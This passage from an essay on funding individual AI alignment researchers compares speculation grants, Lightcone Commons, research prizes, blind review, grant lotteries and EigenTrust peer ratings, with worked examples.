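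Suppose instead that Alice had backed an unfamiliar project and the recommenders had valued the grant at only $5,000. She would have got $15,000 back and had $165,000 left. The researcher would have kept the money, but Alice would have had less to give the next person like him. SFF says she is free to fund things the recommenders won't value, but the budget rule rewards her for predicting their opinions. This restores some of the pressure to agree that separate budgets were supposed to remove.

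The rule discourages speculators from favoring their friends, since a weak grant reduces what they can give later. To protect unusual projects, a funder could wait several years to set the budgets, until there are results to judge, but speculators would then have to wait years to learn how well they had done.

Speculators also influence who gets into the main round. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place, and over 95% of the applications recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. In practice, an applicant has to interest at least one of about 40 people, which is easier than pleasing a committee and doesn't require a reference. But several of the speculators SFF names, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, are established researchers who may find unfamiliar work as hard to judge as mentors do.

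In 2026 SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. The panel can't veto grants. SFF's chief executive admitted that the year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. These problems result from letting a few people support a project that others oppose, because somebody still has to settle the most serious disputes.

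Lightcone Commons uses a process closely related to the S-process, with a shorter application. By November 2026 it expected to give away about $45 million in its first round, up from the $15 million to $25 million Habryka had first predicted. It has also invited "direct grantors" to make immediate grants on their own. The first money allocated to the same project in the next round goes to repaying the direct grantor, so a grantor who supports something the evaluators don't value may not be repaid. Lightcone Commons had not published its results by 1 November, so we don't yet know how many individuals it funded.

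### Prizes for finished work

A contest judge can evaluate an unknown person's research directly, without having to predict whether that person can do good research. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

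About one proposal in six won a full prize, which seems generous for such a hard problem. But the prize money averaged only about $1,400 per proposal, so a contest like this can't replace a stipend, though it can give a newcomer something to show the next funder.

The AI Alignment Awards later offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on two other known problems: why a trained system might pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, and how to build a system that doesn't resist being shut down. As all three problems illustrate, the main weakness of contests for originators is that somebody has to state the problem before anyone can enter. An originator's contribution may be a question that no organiser has thought of.

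Lightcone Infrastructure runs a more recent and broader programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on making AI systems accept correction. Its first round in 2026 awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work, and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December 2026. These prizes still concern one topic, but the researchers chose their own questions within it and didn't have to write to a contest's rules.

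Such prizes can hardly be judged anonymously, since judges have often seen the work online under the researcher's name. They also come too late to fund the work. If a researcher needs $30,000 to live on for a year and has a one-in-six chance of a $20,000 prize, her expected winnings are about $3,300. She'll need savings or a job, as Wentworth and Byrnes did.

SFF has announced the largest new prize in the field, but the $5 million to $20 million is for getting AI companies to let one another inspect their most advanced systems for security risks, not for this sort of research.

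### Hiding names and drawing lots

Some science funders have tried to reduce the influence of reputation by hiding applicants' names from reviewers. The Villum Foundation in Denmark does this in the Villum Experiment, its programme for unusual ideas, so an unknown researcher should get the same reading as a famous professor's former student.

Hiding applicants' identities would be harder in AI alignment. A researcher who has explained her idea in 30 posts would be easy to recognise, and a proposal that left out the posts would lose the best evidence in her favour. A student with an unpublished idea and no references would gain more. But the medical school's experiment suggested that hiding names doesn't make people like unfamiliar ideas.

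A fund could get much of the benefit of anonymous review by hiding names only at first. Its managers would record a score for a two-page summary, then see the applicant's name, past work and references before deciding. They would have to explain any large change in the score. Learning who the applicant is would also let them check for misconduct, which they can't do when review is fully anonymous.

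Some funders go further and award grants partly by lottery. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, began doing this for its small research grants. Assessors decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the Academy then chooses among those at random. It has reported more diverse award-holders since then, but the mix of applicants may also have changed, so the lottery may not explain the whole increase.

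Drawing lots would help the unfamiliar proposal in the opening example. Suppose the fund rejects every proposal with an average score below 2, accepts every one above 3, and draws lots among the rest because it can afford only half of them. The unfamiliar proposal (2.3) and the familiar one (3.0) would then each have a 50% chance of funding. With the cutoff of 2.5, the unfamiliar proposal had no chance and the familiar one was certain to be funded.

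The objection to a lottery is that it discards information. Suppose 20 proposals fall in the middle band, eight of them would succeed, and the fund can afford ten. A lottery would fund four successful projects on average. If the managers' ranking puts six of the eight in the top half, the lottery would fund two fewer successes on average than the ranking would. If their ranking of such similar proposals is little better than guesswork, the lottery would fund almost as many successes and save the managers from arguing over them.

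A fund should check how reliable its scores are before it chooses grantees by lottery. It could ask a second group of managers to score the same 20 proposals without seeing the first scores. If the two groups mostly agree on the top ten, that's a reason to keep ranking proposals, though the agreement may come from a shared bias against unfamiliar work.

A lottery could also help show whether endorsed applicants do well because they are better researchers or because they got the money, since its winners and losers are alike on average. A fund that followed both groups for three years could measure what its grants achieve and check whether winners with strong references did better than other winners.

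With ten winners and ten losers in a round, a fund would need to run many rounds, or pool its results with other funds, before the differences between the two groups meant much. It would also need to keep in touch with people it had turned down by chance, who might not want to answer a survey.

### Letting researchers rate one another

plex has suggested funding more individuals by a method that relies on endorsement more heavily. Researchers would rate one another, and a computer would combine the ratings so that an opinion counts for more if it comes from somebody whom others trust. The method, EigenTrust, resembles the way Google's original ranking gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. SFF's recommenders could choose the researchers whose ratings start the process.

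For example, Ana and Ben start with 50 points each. Ana gives 80% of her trust to Ben and 20% to Cal, a newcomer. Ben gives half of his to Ana and half to Dee. After one step Ben has 40 points, Ana and Dee have 25 each, and Cal has 10. The next step also uses Cal's and Dee's ratings, and the computer repeats this until the totals settle.

This has some advantages over a phone call to a mentor. Cal needs only one well-trusted person to notice his work, and he doesn't have to ask for a reference. The ratings would show when a group of friends trusted mainly each other. They could also cover hundreds of researchers without taking much of any recommender's time. The S-process is awkward for individuals because recommenders have too little time.

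But ratings that decide who gets money will tempt people to trade favours, as some academics trade citations. Starting with a few reliable researchers limits this, because a group of strangers who rate one another highly gets no points unless someone in the trusted network rates one of them. The same safeguard keeps an originator at zero points after every step if nobody in the network has read their work.

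A fund could set aside part of its budget for people with no ratings and have its managers read their proposals. It could also pay a few trusted researchers to read work by people outside the network, so that nobody would score zero just because their work hadn't been read.
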